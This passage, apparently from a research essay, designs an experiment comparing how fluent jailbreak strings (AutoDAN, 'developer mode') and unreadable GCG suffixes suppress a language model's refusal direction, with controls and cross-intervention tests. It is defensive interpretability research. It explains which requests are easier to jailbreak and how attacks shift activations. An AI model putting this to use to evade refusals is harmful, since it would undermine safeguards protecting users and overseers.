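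Another problem is that the AutoDAN string is a reworded version of a well-known human-written jailbreak called "developer mode". Kirch and colleagues' data also includes a developer mode attack, so if a probe trained on one detects the other, the shared template may be the reason. Likewise, a difference between GCG and template AutoDAN may come from starting with a human jailbreak rather than searching from scratch.

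The requests can differ as well, even when researchers start with the same list, because studies often analyze only the successful attacks and each method succeeds on different requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tried them on 100 harmful requests. Requests that triggered a weaker refusal signal before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. If GCG succeeds mostly on such requests and a fluent method also succeeds on harder ones, the activations from their successful attacks will differ even if the strings have the same effect.

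### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest comparison would run one search method with and without the fluency constraint, keeping the model, requests, target phrase, number of tokens and position of the string the same. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN is a good candidate because removing its readability score should produce unreadable strings without changing the rest of the method.

Fluent strings may be weaker, since requiring fluency rules out most candidates. Researchers should therefore compare each fluent string with an unreadable one that makes the target phrase about equally likely. They should include failed attacks, so that the analysis doesn't depend on which requests each kind of string succeeds on. People should also check that the fluent strings are readable.

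Each kind of string needs its own control. For unreadable strings, this would be random tokens of the same length, and for fluent strings, ordinary text that the same search produces when it isn't optimizing for the target phrase. Ben-Tov and colleagues came close to this design when they compared six types of suffix, but they didn't include fluent suffixes found by search.

The controls would also improve the jailbreak vectors. The researchers could subtract activations for random tokens from those for unreadable attack strings, and activations for ordinary text from those for fluent attack strings, instead of measuring both changes from the plain request. The two vectors would then no longer share a baseline, so a similarity between them would be more meaningful.

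The experiment could compare end states using two measurements from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues. The "suffix push" is the drop in the activation's component along the refusal direction. The "orthogonal shift" is the size of the change in all other directions. In their GCG data, a large suffix push was the main sign that a suffix would work on other requests. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model.

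Measuring size alone isn't enough, however. In the invented model above, the successful unreadable string and the successful fluent string both have a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 4, but the orthogonal shifts go in completely different directions. The experiment would also need to measure the angle between the two orthogonal shifts.

The last step is to learn an intervention on one kind of string and test it on the other. The table lists one such test for each meaning of "the same way".

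| Meaning | Test | Expected result if both kinds work alike |
|---|---|---|
| Same end state | Subtract the vector for unreadable strings during fluent attacks | The fluent attacks fail about as often as unreadable ones do |
| Same route | Find the attention heads that unreadable strings depend on and weaken their contributions during fluent attacks | The fluent attacks fail about as often as unreadable ones do |
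| Same information | Find out what the important tokens in unreadable strings contribute, then remove that content from the fluent strings | The fluent strings lose their effect |

The third test is the hardest because it requires knowing what the unreadable tokens contribute. Replacing them with many different tokens could give a first answer, and rewording the fluent strings would show whether their effect depends on their meaning.

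Each test needs two controls, an equally strong random change and vectors from strings that don't work, because the Italian vector also blocked many attacks. The models should still answer harmless requests, since an intervention that makes a model refuse everything would stop both kinds of attack.

Researchers should run all three tests in both directions, because fluent strings might use the same attention heads as unreadable ones plus some others. In that case, weakening the heads found with unreadable strings would leave part of the fluent attack intact, while weakening those found with fluent strings would stop both kinds of attack. Researchers who tested only the second direction would wrongly conclude that both kinds use the same heads.
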